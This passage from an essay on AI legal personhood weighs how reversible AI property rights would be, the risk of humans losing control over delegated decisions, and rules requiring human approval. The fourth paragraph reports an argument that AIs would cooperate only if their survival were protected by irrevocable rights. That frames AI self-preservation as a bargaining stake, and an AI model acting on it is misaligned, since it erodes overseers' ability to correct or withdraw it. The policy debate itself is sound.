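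The critic has a better argument, which is that AI rights are hard to reverse. If humans own the AIs, a legislature that regrets how much it has delegated can order the owners to take decisions back from the AIs. It may have to compensate the owners, but the money will go to humans. If AIs own themselves and half the economy, the legislature must take power from legal persons who can sue, hire lobbyists and perhaps vote. Paying them full compensation would leave them just as rich. A mistaken ban on AI rights is easier to correct, because legislators can grant rights later without taking any away.

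An advocate can answer that the legal power to reverse a decision is of little use if using it would do too much damage. A country whose hospitals, power stations and food supply all depend on AIs cannot simply switch them off, whoever owns them. Once humans have forgotten how to do the work and competitors would exploit any interruption, the loss of control is already practically permanent, and AI ownership may add little to it.

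This answer is convincing about a late stage of automation, but much less so about an early one. While people can still run hospitals and power stations themselves, they can take decisions back from AI, and AI property rights could make that harder. Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late, so the rights would be in place when humans would lose the most by giving up the power to reverse course.

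Rights that humans could easily withdraw, such as those that come with personhood like a company's, would reduce this drawback, but an AI would have less reason to trust them. Alexander and Simon suggest that, when survival is at stake, only rights that no state may revoke might reliably get AIs to cooperate. If they are right, humans would have to choose between keeping the power to withdraw rights and gaining AIs' trust. A compromise could permanently protect an AI's existence while letting legislatures adjust the limit on how much it may own.

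Whatever rights AIs had, humans would still need rules about what they delegate to them. Ohio's ban on AI managers is a crude example. A stronger rule could require that people understand and approve certain decisions, such as how a government spends its money or when it uses force, and that enough trained staff remain to make those decisions without AI. This would directly address the loss of control that could still happen if AI personhood were banned. But it would be expensive, and a state that adopted it alone might lose business to neighbours that let AIs make decisions faster.
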